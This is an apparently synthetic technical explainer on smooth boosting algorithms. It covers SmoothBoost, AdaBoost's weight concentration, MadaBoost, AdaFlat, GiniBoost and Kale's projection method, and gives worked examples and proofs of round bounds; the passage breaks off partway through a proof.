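# Smooth Boosting: Why Limiting the Weight on Each Example Gives Noise Tolerance and Dense Hard-Core Measures

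## Boosting and the limit on example weights

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that build an accurate classifier out of many inaccurate ones. The inaccurate classifiers come from a weak learner, a procedure that takes weighted examples and returns a rule that classifies them slightly better than a coin toss would. A boosting algorithm runs the weak learner many times on the same examples, with different weights each time, and combines the resulting rules by vote. In smooth boosting, no example may have more than a fixed multiple of its ordinary weight.

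*The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses of boosting that the limit addresses. Without the limit, a few corrupted examples can receive much of the weight and mislead the weak learner. The booster can also produce unusual distributions over the examples, and a weak learner that works on ordinary distributions can fail on these.

### The boosting loop

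The examples form a fixed set of size m, and each is an input x with a label y of +1 or −1. A distribution D gives every example a weight, and the weights sum to 1. A rule's weighted accuracy under D is the total weight of the examples it labels correctly, and its advantage, γ, is that accuracy minus 1/2. Coin tossing has advantage 0, a rule that is right on 60% of the weight has advantage 0.1, and a perfect rule has advantage 1/2.

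The correlation between the rule and the labels is the weighted average of y times the rule's output. For a rule with outputs +1 and −1, this product is +1 on the examples it gets right and −1 on the rest, so a rule with weighted accuracy 1/2 + γ has correlation (1/2 + γ) − (1/2 − γ) = 2γ. The same definition covers rules whose outputs lie between −1 and +1.

Papers use definitions of γ that differ by a factor of two. Hatano (2006), in *Smooth Boosting Using an Information-Based Criterion*, writes the error of a weak rule as 1/2 − γ/2, which makes γ the correlation. Some authors call the correlation the "edge", while others use that word for the advantage. The difference matters because the number of rounds usually grows with 1/γ², which, for a rule that is correct 60% of the time, is 100 if γ is the advantage and 25 if γ is the correlation. In every formula below, γ is the advantage.

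The loop itself is short.

1. Give every example the weight 1/m.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples and keep the rule it returns.
3. Raise the weights of the examples that the rule got wrong, relative to those it got right.
4. Go back to step 2. After enough rounds, classify each input by a vote of all the rules.

A weak learner that cannot use weights directly can train on a random sample in which heavier examples appear more often. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, compare the weak learner to a horse-racing expert who cannot state a complete betting strategy. When shown the records of some races, however, the expert can offer a rule of thumb for them, such as betting on the horse that has recently won the most races. The gambler must decide which races to show the expert and how to combine the rules of thumb.

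Reweighting the examples corresponds to choosing which races to show the expert. If the gambler shows the same races every time, the expert may well give the same rule every time, and a vote among identical rules is no better than one of them. Suppose that rule A is right on 600 of 1,000 examples, and that we then raise the weights of the 400 it misses until they make up half of the total weight. Rule A now has a weighted accuracy of exactly 50%, which is no better than guessing, so the weak learner has to return a different rule. If the new rule, B, has a weighted accuracy of 60%, its success rates on the 400 and the 600 must add up to 120%. Even if B is right on all of the 600, it must also be right on at least 80 of the examples that A missed.

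The booster makes progress only because the weak learner's guarantee holds under the weights the booster chooses. The classical theory therefore requires a weak learner that succeeds on every distribution, even when, as Blanc and colleagues note, the only aim is to learn well under one fixed and known distribution. How much of this strong requirement the booster needs depends on how far the weights are from equal.

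### How AdaBoost's weights concentrate

In AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, they can stray very far. Write hₜ for the rule from round t and εₜ = 1/2 − γₜ for its weighted error. AdaBoost computes a coefficient

αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ)

and then updates the weight of each example i by

Dₜ₊₁(i) = Dₜ(i) · exp(−αₜ yᵢ hₜ(xᵢ)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is whatever number makes the new weights sum to 1. The product yᵢhₜ(xᵢ) is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong, so correct answers shrink a weight and mistakes enlarge it. The final classifier takes the sign of the sum of αₜhₜ(x) over all rounds, which gives the better rules a larger say in the vote.

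Freund and Schapire show that this vote misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−2Σγₜ²) of the training examples. With an advantage of 0.1 in every round, the bound drops below 5% after 150 rounds. After 346 rounds it is below one in a thousand, so the vote makes no mistakes on a training set of 1,000 examples. Unlike earlier boosters, AdaBoost does not require γ to be known in advance.

The drawback of this speed is that the weights can become very uneven. At an advantage of 0.1, a mistake multiplies an example's weight by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 relative to a correct answer. Watanabe and Domingo's *MadaBoost* gives the same update as a factor of β = √((1 − 2γ)/(1 + 2γ)) for a correct answer and 1/β for a mistake, again a ratio of 1.5. These factors compound over the rounds. Suppose two examples start with equal weight, and over 100 rounds the rules misclassify one of them 50 times and the other 30 times.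 The twenty extra mistakes leave the first example with 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times the weight of the second.

If every rule has an advantage of exactly 0.1, each miss multiplies an example's share of the total weight by 1/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25, and each correct answer multiplies it by 1/(2 × 0.6), or about 0.83. In a set of 1,000, an example that the rules miss 27 times in a row goes from 0.1% of the weight to about 41%. Another rule that missed it could be right on at most 59% of the weight, which is below the 60% that the weak learner guarantees, so the next rule has to get this example right. If the example's label is wrong, the rule has to reproduce the error, and it can then reach 60% while being right on less than a third of the weight on the other 999 examples.

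Concentrating weight on a few examples can be useful. Freund and Schapire reproduce the images that had the largest weights when AdaBoost learned to read handwritten digits. After 12 rounds these included a 4 on which the combined vote was split evenly between 1 and 4, and further training on such a digit seems worthwhile. But AdaBoost updates an example's weight using only whether each round's hypothesis classified it correctly, so it treats an ambiguous digit and a mislabelled one in the same way. AdaBoost often does badly on noisy data, and Dietterich suggested in 2000 that these skewed weights were the reason. *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) cites that suggestion as indirect empirical evidence for smooth boosting. "Indirect" seems right, because the suggestion concerns why AdaBoost fails and is not a test of an algorithm that caps the weights.

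### Measures, density and smooth distributions

The limit is easiest to state before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. A measure M assigns each example a number between 0 and 1. The sum of these numbers is |M|, and their average, |M|/m, is the density of M. Dividing each number by |M| gives the distribution D(i) = M(i)/|M|.

For κ between 0 and 1, a distribution over m examples is κ-smooth if no example has probability above 1/(κm), which is 1/κ times its probability under the uniform distribution. A smooth booster is a boosting algorithm that gives the weak learner only κ-smooth distributions, for some κ fixed in advance.

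Dividing a measure M with density at least κ by its sum |M| gives a κ-smooth distribution. The sum is at least κm and each M(i) is at most 1, so M(i)/|M| is at most 1/(κm). Abbas, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *QuantumBoost*. Their booster keeps the density of its measure high, so it needs no separate check that the distribution is smooth.

A smooth distribution can also be converted back into a dense measure, as Klivans and Servedio describe in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets*. Dividing a κ-smooth distribution by its largest probability gives a measure whose heaviest example has weight 1 and whose density is at least κ. The rescaling is necessary because a measure can have low density even if it normalizes to a smooth distribution. For example, a measure that gives every example weight 0.01 has density 0.01, but it normalizes to the uniform distribution, which is the smoothest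 possible.

With m = 1,000 and κ = 0.05, the cap is 1/50, so no example may hold more than 2% of the weight, twenty times the 0.1% it would have if all weights were equal. At least 50 examples must therefore share the total. The AdaBoost example above would exceed this cap at its fourteenth consecutive miss.

A smaller κ means a looser limit. At κ = 1, only the uniform distribution qualifies. At κ = 0.5, an example may hold up to twice its uniform share of the weight, and at κ = 1/m, one example may hold all of it, so there is no limit. Notation also varies between papers. Hatano measures smoothness by the multiple of the uniform share that an example may hold, so a distribution that Abbas and colleagues call 0.05-smooth is 20-smooth in his notation.

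Density determines how many draws the booster needs when it samples fresh examples from a large pool instead of storing a fixed set. The booster can draw an example at random, keep it with probability M(i), and otherwise throw it back. The examples it keeps follow the distribution that M induces, and the share it keeps equals the density of M. Hatano uses this procedure, called boosting by filtering. At density 0.05, it takes twenty draws on average to obtain one example for the weak learner, so a very sparse measure is slow to sample from as well as skewed.

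When κm is a whole number, such as the 50 above, the κ-smooth distributions are exactly the mixtures (weighted averages) of uniform distributions on sets of κm examples. Each of these uniform distributions puts every example in its set at the cap and gives the rest zero weight. For instance, with four examples and κ = 1/2, the weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) are an equal mixture of the uniform distribution on examples 1 and 2 and the uniform distribution on examples 1 and 3.

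The proof is geometric. The κ-smooth distributions form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and every point of a polytope is a mixture of its corners. Two weights at a corner cannot both lie strictly between zero and the cap. If they did, a little weight could move from one to the other in either direction, so the point would be in the middle of a line segment within the polytope and could not be a corner. A single weight cannot lie strictly between zero and the cap either, because all the other weights would be zero or at the cap, and the total of 1 is a whole multiple of the cap. Every corner therefore has κm examples at the cap and the rest at zero.

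A fixed rule's accuracy under a κ-smooth distribution is therefore a weighted average of its accuracies on sets of κm examples. For instance, if a rule is right at least 60% of the time on every set of 50 from 1,000 examples, it is right at least 60% of the time under every 0.05-smooth distribution on those examples.

The same inference fails for a weak learner, because the learner may choose a different rule for each set. Suppose there are four examples and six rules, one for each pair of examples, and each rule is right on its own pair and wrong on the other two examples. Every pair then has a perfect rule, but with equal weight on all four examples, each rule is right exactly half the time. A guarantee about sets is therefore too weak for boosting, and the weak learner has to succeed on the mixtures as well.

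The weak learner only has to succeed on smooth weightings. In the 2026 paper *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, for example, the weak-learning condition requires an edge only on weightings that are smooth enough. But reaching a target error requires the condition to hold for weightings whose density is proportional to that target, so higher accuracy still requires a weak learner that can handle less ordinary mixtures of examples.

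### Where the limit came from

The idea of a weight limit arose partly outside machine learning. Kearns and Valiant had asked whether a learner barely better than guessing could always be turned into an accurate one, and Schapire proved in 1989 that it could. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, then gave a booster that combines the smallest possible number of rules; Blanc and colleagues count his work among the first explorations of smooth boosting. In 1995, the year Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost, Impagliazzo was studying functions that small circuits cannot compute well. He built a sequence of dense measures to find a hard-core measure, on which every small circuit does barely better than guessing. Jackson used boosting in 1997 to learn DNF formulas (an OR of several ANDs) under the uniform distribution, with a learner that could query the function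 at inputs of its choice. Weak learners for DNF formulas exist on smooth distributions, but nobody knows one that works on all distributions. In 1999 Klivans and Servedio showed that Impagliazzo's construction was a boosting algorithm. Domingo and Watanabe published MadaBoost in 2000, which keeps AdaBoost's update but never lets a weight rise above its starting value. Servedio combined these ideas in SmoothBoost, presented at a conference in 2001 and published in a journal in 2003, and proved that its weights stay under the limit in every round.

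## How SmoothBoost works, step by step

SmoothBoost takes m labelled examples, a weak learner and three numbers as input. The number γ is the advantage the weak learner guarantees, θ is the margin the final vote should reach, and κ is the share of training examples on which the vote may fall short of that margin. The choice of κ also sets the weight limit, because the booster stops as soon as the density of its measure drops below κ. Servedio requires κ to be between 0 and 1, γ below 1/2, and θ between 0 and γ.

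Each weak rule may output any number from −1 to +1. An output of 0.3 is a mild preference for +1, and an output of 0 is an abstention. Servedio defines the rule's error as half the weighted average of |hₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ|, the distance between its output and the label. The rule has advantage γ if this error is at most 1/2 − γ. Because the distance equals 1 − yᵢhₜ(xᵢ), this condition is equivalent to a correlation of at least 2γ, where the correlation is the weighted average of yᵢhₜ(xᵢ).

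### The algorithm

1. Give every example a score N₀(i) = 0 and a weight M₁(i) = 1. Set t = 1.
2. If the density |Mₜ|/m is below κ, go to step 6.
3. Scale the weights to the distribution Dₜ(i) = Mₜ(i)/|Mₜ|, run the weak learner on it, and keep the rule hₜ.
4. Update every score: Nₜ(i) = Nₜ₋₁(i) + yᵢhₜ(xᵢ) − θ.
5. Set every new weight: Mₜ₊₁(i) = 1 if Nₜ(i) is negative, and (1 − γ)^(Nₜ(i)/2) otherwise. Add 1 to t and go back to step 2.
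6. Let T be the number of rules and f(x) their average output on x. Classify x by the sign of f(x).

An example's score is the total amount by which the rules so far have exceeded the margin θ on it. If the rules output only +1 or −1, a correct answer adds 1 − θ to the score and a mistake subtracts 1 + θ. The example's weight is 1 when its score is zero or below, and each point above zero multiplies the weight by √(1 − γ).

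SmoothBoost requires less bookkeeping than AdaBoost. Every rule has one vote, and Izdebski and de Wolf (2020) point out in *Improved Quantum Boosting* that the booster never has to calculate a rule's accuracy. An example's weight depends only on the rules' answers to that example, whereas AdaBoost's coefficient αₜ depends on the rule's error over the whole set. The update therefore works on examples that arrive one at a time, and Chen, Lin and Lu (2012) adapt it for that purpose in *An Online Boosting Algorithm with Theoretical Justifications*. They write the same weighting formula in one line as min{(1 − γ)^(N/2), 1}.

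κ appears only in step 2. If two runs use the same data and the same deterministic learner but different values of κ, they go through identical rounds until the run with the larger κ stops.

### A run with κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1

Servedio recommends a margin of θ = γ/(2 + γ), which is 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048, when γ is 0.1. A correct answer then raises an example's score by 0.952, and a mistake lowers it by 1.048. If the rules get an example right exactly 11 times in 21 (about 52.4%), its score ends at zero, so they must get it right more often than that for its weight to fall for good. No example can have more than 1/(κm) = 20/m of the total weight.

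The table follows four examples through the first six rounds, with rules that answer only +1 or −1.

| Example | Answers in rounds 1 to 6 | Weight after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | After 6 | Score after 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right every time | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.860 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.740 | 5.71 |
| B | right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.914 | 1.71 |
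| C | wrong, wrong, then right four times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.914 | 1.71 |
| D | wrong every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −6.29 |

After four correct answers, A has a score of 3.81 and a weight of 0.9^1.905, or about 0.82. D keeps its starting weight, and its share of the total grows only because the weights of other examples fall.

C shows that mistakes lower an example's score even when its weight is already at the maximum. Two early mistakes take C's score to −2.10, and two correct answers bring it back only to −0.19, so C still has full weight after round 4. B and C end with the same score because they have the same number of correct answers, and the order doesn't affect the total. An example that the rules miss 100 times in a row needs 110 correct answers to return to a score of zero, and it keeps full weight throughout.

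In the earlier case, with the same advantage, AdaBoost moved about 41% of the weight onto one of 1,000 examples after 27 straight misses. SmoothBoost would give that example at most 0.39% of the total. The missed example would have weight 1, and the other 999 would each have at least 0.258, the weight of an example that the rules have got right 27 times in a row. The missed example's share would be less than four times its uniform share and well below the 2% cap.

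The length of the run depends on how the correct answers are spread across the examples. An example's weight falls to 0.05 when its score reaches 56.9. If every rule were perfect, every score would rise by 0.952 a round, and the density would drop below 0.05 after 60 rounds. No run with these settings can be shorter, since no score can rise faster. If each rule is instead right on 60% of the examples, and the correct answers are spread evenly so that each example gets one in three rounds out of five, scores rise by about 0.152 a round and take about 374 rounds to reach 56.9.

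### The weight limit and the margin

The smoothness guarantee follows from the stopping rule. The weak learner runs in round t only if the density of Mₜ is at least κ, and scaling a measure that dense to sum to 1 gives a κ-smooth distribution.

The margin guarantee takes one more step. Adding up the score changes from all T rounds gives

final score of example i = T · (yᵢf(xᵢ) − θ),

where yᵢf(xᵢ) is the example's margin. If the margin is θ or less, the final score is zero or negative, and the example still has weight 1. The number of such examples is therefore at most the total weight at the end. The loop stopped because that total was below κm, so fewer than a κ share of the examples have a margin of θ or less.

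With m = 1,000 and the settings above, at most 49 examples end with a margin of 0.048 or less. If the rules output only +1 or −1, more than 52.4% of them are right on each of the other examples. Those examples all have a positive margin, so the vote misclassifies fewer than 5% of the training set.

Neither proof uses the weak learner's guarantee, so if the loop stops, its distributions were smooth and its vote has the promised margins, even if some rules were worse than guessing. The argument also applies before the loop stops. Izdebski and de Wolf state that after any round t, the share of examples misclassified by the vote of the rules so far is at most the density |Mₜ₊₁|/m. A user can therefore track an upper bound on the training error as the loop runs.

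The bound can be loose because the total also includes the reduced weights of examples that the vote classifies correctly. In the evenly spread run above, every example ends with a margin of about 0.2 and is classified correctly, but the density is just under 0.05.

All this concerns the training examples. To bound the error on new examples too, Izdebski and de Wolf set κ to half the error they will accept and use enough training examples that the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most the other half.

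### Why the loop stops

The weak learner's guarantee is needed to show that the density eventually falls below κ. Servedio proves that if every rule has advantage at least γ on its distribution, and θ = γ/(2 + γ), then

T < 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)).

For κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4,216.4, so the loop stops after at most 4,216 rounds.

The proof gives upper and lower bounds on the sum of Mₜ(i)yᵢhₜ(xᵢ) over all examples and rounds. Correct answers add to this sum and mistakes subtract from it, each in proportion to the example's weight in that round. W denotes the total weight over all T rounds, |M₁| + |M₂| + … + |M_T|.

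The weak learner gives the lower bound. Its hypothesis in round t has a correlation of at least 2γ under Dₜ, so that round contributes at least 2γ|Mₜ| to the sum, and the whole sum is at least 2γW.

The upper bound comes from the way weights fall as scores rise. Servedio shows that the sum is less than γW + 2m/(γ√(1 − γ)). Together the two bounds give

γW < 2m/(γ√(1 − γ)).

Every round that ran had a total weight of at least κm, so W is at least κmT. Substituting this for W and dividing by γκm gives the bound on T.

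The harder part is the upper bound, and it works one example at a time. By step 4, yᵢhₜ(xᵢ) equals the change in the example's score plus θ. The example's contribution is therefore θ times the sum of its weights, plus the sum of each score change multiplied by the weight in that round. It remains to show that this last sum is less than

2/(γ√(1 − γ)) + (γ − θ) × (the sum of the example's weights).

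Adding the θ part gives γ times the sum of the weights, and adding up over all m examples gives the upper bound.

If we plot the example's score against time and join the points with straight lines, the resulting line starts at zero and goes up and down. Servedio pairs stretches where the line climbs through a range of scores with stretches where it falls through the same range. When no more pairs are possible, the remaining stretches all go in the same direction and together lead from zero to the final score.

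In each pair of stretches, the climb adds to the sum and the fall subtracts from it, so they would cancel exactly if the example had the same weight both times. But the weight in a round depends on the score at the start of that round. The climbing round starts at or below the bottom of the shared range, where the weight is higher, and the falling round starts at or above the top. The climb therefore counts for slightly more than the fall.

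For example, suppose γ = 0.1 and a score rises from 0 to 0.952 in one round, then falls to −0.095 in the next. The rise has weight 1 and the fall has weight 0.951, so the two don't fully cancel over the range they share, from 0 to 0.952. The remainder is 0.952 × (1 − 0.951), or about 0.047.

The leftover cannot be much larger than this, because a score moves only a little in one round. It rises by at most 1 − θ and falls by at most 1 + θ, so the two rounds start from scores at most 2 apart. The exponent in the weight formula is half the score, so a gap of 2 changes the weight by a factor of 1 − γ at most, and all but a share γ of the climb cancels. Servedio then compares the leftover with the example's weights in the two rounds and shows that choosing θ = γ/(2 + γ) keeps the leftover to at most γ − θ per unit of weight.

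The unpaired stretches are easier to handle. If the final score is negative, they all go down and only reduce the sum. If it is positive, they climb through each score from zero to the final value exactly once. A climb counts for less at higher scores, and the area under the weight curve is finite however high the score goes. With an allowance for each round using the weights set at its start, this area is less than 2/(γ√(1 − γ)), or about 21 when γ is 0.1. Even if an example is classified correctly in thousands of rounds, its net climb never contributes more than this. Rules with a real advantage must therefore keep classifying examples that still have weight correctly, and eventually too little weight remains.

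Guaranteeing a positive margin θ increases the bound on the number of rounds. With θ = 0, Servedio's proof gives a bound of roughly 4/(3κγ²), or about 2,670 rounds at these settings, but it then guarantees only that the vote has a margin above zero on more than 95% of the examples. In the 2001 version of his paper, Servedio says he would like to see a booster that chooses its own margin, and one that is equally smooth but replaces the factor 1/κ with its logarithm. Abbas and colleagues list later smooth boosters that achieve the logarithmic factor.

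The bound of 4,216 rounds is a worst case, more than ten times the length of the evenly spread run, so it is a poor choice for a fixed number of rounds. Chen and colleagues had to fix the number of weak learners in advance for their online version, and it did not perform very well when they used the theoretical maximum. They explain that the surplus learners receive examples with small weights and barely update, but still vote. They dealt with this by learning how much weight to give each vote.

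### When γ is wrong

In practice nobody may know the weak learner's true advantage. Write g for the true value and γ for the value given to SmoothBoost. The upper bound in the proof does not depend on the learner, and the lower bound becomes 2gW. The same calculation then gives

T < 2/(κγ(2g − γ)√(1 − γ)),

provided that γ is less than 2g. The next table shows the result for a learner whose true advantage is 0.1, with κ = 0.05.

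| γ given to SmoothBoost | Margin θ | Most rounds the loop can take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.024 | 5,471 |
| 0.10 | 0.048 | 4,216 |
| 0.15 | 0.070 | 5,784 |
| 0.19 | 0.087 | 23,391 |
| 0.20 | 0.091 | no bound |

Setting γ to half its true value increases the worst-case number of rounds by about 30% and halves the margin. Setting it too high is riskier, because the bound on the number of rounds grows without limit as γ approaches twice the true value.

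Beyond that point the loop may never stop. Suppose γ is set to 0.1, but each rule is right on only 52% of the examples, and each example gets 13 correct answers in every 25 rounds. Those 25 rounds change its score by 13 − 12 − 25 × 0.048, or about −0.19. All the scores drift below zero, every weight returns to 1, and the density stays at 1. The rules are better than guessing, but their correlation of 0.04 is less than the 0.048 that each round subtracts.

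SmoothBoost never calculates a rule's accuracy, so the algorithm as written does not detect this. One simple check is to compute each rule's correlation under Dₜ and compare it with 2γ, which takes a single pass over the data. Another is to count rounds. If the loop completes 4,217 rounds with the settings above, at least one rule must have had an advantage below 0.1.

The round count also gives a way to search for γ. Izdebski and de Wolf suggest trying exponentially smaller guesses until the resulting vote has a small training error. With guesses of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the user abandons a run after at most 322, 1,118 and 4,216 rounds, respectively. The total is at most 5,656 rounds, about a third more than the limit for the last run alone. A guess that is too high can waste time, but it cannot make a bad result look good, because the margin guarantee holds whenever the loop meets its stopping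 condition.

A weak learner may also fail by chance. Izdebski and de Wolf consider one that fails a third of the time, and suggest running it several times per round and keeping a rule that passes an accuracy test. If each run uses fresh random examples and the test makes no errors, then with twelve runs per round, the chance that even one of 4,216 rounds has no successful run is below 1%.

### When κ is too small

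A small κ guarantees a low training error. Getting it to zero requires κ to be at most 1/m, which removes the weight limit altogether. Izdebski and de Wolf put the number of rounds in this case at the order of m/γ². For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, the bound is about 211,000 rounds.

SmoothBoost can fail at much larger values of κ if the rules never get some examples right, perhaps because the labels are wrong. If 30 of 1,000 examples are like this, each keeps weight 1, so the density can never fall below 0.03, and the loop cannot stop with κ at 0.03 or less. When the total weight reaches 75, these 30 examples make up 40% of it, and a rule that misses them all can be right on at most 60%. Below that total, no such rule can have an advantage of 0.1, so κ = 0.05 is already too small for these data. With κ = 0.1, the total weight is at least 100 whenever the learner runs, so the 30 examples make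 up at most 30% of it and an advantage of 0.1 is still possible.

The symptoms are that the density levels off above κ and the correlations fall below 2γ while the same examples keep weight 1 round after round. A learner flexible enough to fit the wrong labels would show neither symptom, because it would start to match the wrong labels on the 30 examples and the density would keep falling.

Because κ affects only the stopping test, the user can stop a stalled run like this one at any round and keep the vote. If the density is 0.075 at that point, the vote misclassifies at most 7.5% of the training examples, and no distribution in the run gave any example more than about 13 times its uniform share.

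### When outputs leave the range from −1 to +1

The proofs of the weight limit and the margin still hold when a rule outputs 5 or 500, but a margin of 0.048 means little if single votes can be that large. The bound on the number of rounds fails because it assumes that scores change by at most 1 + θ per round.

The error measure and the correlation also no longer agree. With equal weights on 1,000 examples, a rule that outputs 201 times the correct label on one example and 0 on the rest has a correlation of 0.201 with the labels. It therefore passes a test for γ = 0.1 although it abstains on 999 examples. Servedio's original definition of error uses the distance |h − y|, which penalises the overshoot, so this rule has an error of about 0.6, worse than guessing. After the round, the one example has a very small weight, but the learner could pass the correlation test again by raising its output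 there to about 7.9 million. It could keep doing this in later rounds while the density stayed near 0.999.

A rule whose outputs fall outside the range from −1 to +1 can be rescaled by dividing every output by the largest absolute value it can have. Servedio rescales the halfspace learner that he combines with SmoothBoost by dividing by a bound on the lengths of the vectors involved, which keeps every output between −1 and +1. The correlation shrinks by the same factor, so γ has to shrink as well. If a rule has outputs between −5 and +5 and a correlation of 0.5, the scaled rule has a correlation of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.05.

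Outputs coded as 0 and 1 cause a similar problem, even though they are within the permitted range. SmoothBoost treats a 0 as an abstention, so a correct "no" on an example labelled −1 lowers the example's score by θ instead of raising it. Examples with that label never gain score, so they keep weight 1 throughout, and the density cannot fall below their share of the data.

### When the density has to be estimated

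Step 2 needs the sum of all the weights, which is easy to compute for 1,000 stored examples but infeasible when the examples are all 2ⁿ strings of n bits and n is large. Jackson, Tamon and Yamakami (2019), in *Quantum DNF Learnability Revisited*, run SmoothBoost in this setting and estimate the density from a random sample. Their estimate may be off by up to κ/3, so they continue as long as it is above 2κ/3. When the loop stops, the true density is at most κ, as before, but while the loop runs it may be as low as κ/3. An example can then have up to 3/κ times its uniform share. For κ = 0.05, that is 60 times instead of 20.

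The sample needs on the order of log(T)/κ² inputs, and every round can use the same sample. Izdebski and de Wolf estimate the sum to within a factor of 1.1 with a quantum counting routine. With κ = 0.05, this approximation raises the cap only from 20 to 22 times the uniform share, and the bound on the training error from 5% to 5.5%.

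## Choosing a smooth booster and counting its cost

SmoothBoost becomes slow when the target error κ is small. With an advantage of 0.1, lowering κ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound on its rounds from 4,216 to 210,818, while AdaBoost's bound rises only from 150 to 346. Other smooth boosters keep the same limit on the weights but update them differently, and the fastest needs about four times as many rounds as AdaBoost.

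For a given target error, the limit cannot be much tighter. Suppose κ is 0.05 and in every round the weak learner returns a rule that misclassifies only the same 2% of the examples. Those examples can never hold more than 40% of the weight, so the rule always meets the guarantee for γ = 0.1, and no vote among such rules corrects the 2%. In general, a booster with limit κ may be unable to reduce the error below κ(1/2 − γ). The boosters below all reach an error of κ, which is within about a factor of two of the best possible when γ is small.

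### Additive and multiplicative updates

Impagliazzo's construction changes the weights by addition. Gavinsky, in *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning*, turns this construction into the booster AdaFlat. As in SmoothBoost, each example has a score that starts at zero, and its weight is 1 while the score is zero or below. As the score rises from 0 to 1, the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0. In each round, AdaFlat adds s·yh(x) to the score, where the step s is twice the product of the current density and the new rule's advantage. In the first round, with density 1 and an advantage of 0.1, a correct answer lowers an example's weight from 1 to 0.8.

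The proof of the bound on the number of rounds uses the area under each example's weight curve from zero to its current score, counted as negative if the score is negative. This area starts at zero and never exceeds 1/2. A round with step s raises the average area by at least 2sγμ − s²/2, where μ is the density. The first term comes from the rule's advantage, and the second accounts for the fall in weight during the step. The best step, s = 2γμ, gives a gain of 2γ²μ². Misclassified examples have weight 1, so μ is at least κ as long as the vote misclassifies at least a κ share of the examples. The loop therefore ends within 1/(4κ²γ²) rounds, or 10,000 for κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1.

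The square on κ comes from the s²/2 term, which the proof includes for every example, even those with almost no weight. To keep the sum of these terms below the gain, the step has to shrink with the density. At density 0.05, the step is only 0.01.

A multiplicative update changes each weight in proportion to its size, so the gain and the penalty from a step both shrink with the density, and the step size does not have to shrink too. This removes one factor of 1/κ from the bound on the number of rounds. Hatano proves this for GiniBoost, which gives each rule two voting weights, one for its +1 answers and one for its −1 answers. Its loss starts at 1 and falls by at least μγ² per round, so GiniBoost needs at most 1/(κγ²) rounds. Like AdaFlat, it is adaptive, meaning that it uses each rule's measured advantage and does not need γ in advance.

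MadaBoost uses AdaBoost's update but never lets a weight rise above its starting value. This cap makes progress hard to measure, because an example at the cap can go from badly misclassified to nearly right without its weight changing. Watanabe and Domingo therefore track an imaginary weight for each example that keeps changing above the cap. They show that the total of these imaginary weights starts at 1 and falls by at least κγ²/2 per round, so MadaBoost runs for at most 2/(κγ²) rounds.

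Watanabe and Domingo's proof covers a variant of MadaBoost that updates as if each rule had about half its real advantage, and it assumes that the advantages never increase from one round to the next. If a later rule has a larger advantage than the one before it, the booster can keep using the earlier, smaller advantage, which slows the run but does not stop it. They report that in their experiments MadaBoost boosted about as well as AdaBoost, although the bound they could prove is far worse.

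### Projecting onto dense measures

Kale proposed a different approach in 2007. His booster makes an ordinary multiplicative update, which can lower the density below κ, and then replaces the measure with the closest one of density κ. Barak, Hardt and Kale developed the method for domains too large to list in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections* (2009).

"Closest" here refers to relative entropy. For a new measure M and an old measure N, it is the sum over all examples of

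M ln(M/N) + N − M,

which is zero when the two are equal. If M has already raised an example's weight above N, the cost of raising it slightly further is ln(M/N), the logarithm of the factor applied so far. The cheapest way to add weight is therefore to raise all the examples by the same factor. When an example reaches weight 1 it stops there, and the others continue to rise together. Barak and colleagues prove that the projection is exactly min(1, cN), where c is the smallest number, 1 or above, that brings the density up to κ.

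If ten examples have weights 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and seven of 0.1, and κ is 0.3, the weights add up to 2.1 and the target is 3. Multiplying every weight by 3/2.1, or about 1.43, would raise the first to 1.14, and cutting it back to 1 would leave a total of only 2.86. With the first weight fixed at 1, the others must add up to 2 instead of 1.3, so c is 2/1.3, or about 1.54. The new weights are about 1, 0.62, 0.31 and seven of 0.15. The first example's share of the total drops from 38% to the cap of 33%, and the other nine weights stay in the same proportions to one another.

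In general, the multiplier c can be very large. If the weights are 1, 1, 0.001 and seven zeros, only the third can rise, and raising it to 1 requires a c of 1,000. In Kale's booster, c is at most 1/(1 − γ), or about 1.11 when γ is 0.1. A round multiplies no weight by less than 1 − γ, so multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) afterward would return every weight to at least its previous value.

In the first round, each of 1,000 examples starts with weight κ = 0.05, for a total of 50. If the rule is right on 600 of them, their weights drop to 0.045 and the total falls to 47. The projection then multiplies all the weights by 50/47, so the correctly classified examples end at 0.048 and the others at 0.053. This keeps the density at κ in every round, whereas SmoothBoost's weights start at 1 and its density falls until the loop stops. At this pace, an example that the rules keep missing reaches the maximum weight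 of 1 after 49 rounds.

### Why 1/κ becomes a logarithm

The proof measures how far the booster's distribution is from the examples that the final vote gets wrong. Abbas and colleagues write the proof for distributions instead of measures. It is simplest when every projection is exact.

Suppose that after T rounds the majority vote is wrong on a set E containing at least a fraction κ of the m examples. Let U be the uniform distribution on E, and define the distance in round t as the relative entropy from U to the booster's distribution Dₜ, the sum of U ln(U/Dₜ) over the examples in E. D₁ is uniform on all the examples, so the distance starts at ln(m/|E|), which is at most ln(1/κ). Relative entropy is never negative, so the distance can fall by at most ln(1/κ) over the whole run.

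Write p for the rule's accuracy under Dₜ and q for its accuracy on E. The update multiplies the weight of each correctly classified example by 1 − γ, and it changes the distance by at most

γ[(1 + γ)q − p].

The weak learner guarantees that p is at least 1/2 + γ. The majority is wrong on every example in E, so each example gets a correct answer in at most half of the rounds, and q averages at most 1/2. The average change in distance per round is therefore at most γ[(1 + γ)/2 − 1/2 − γ] = −γ²/2.

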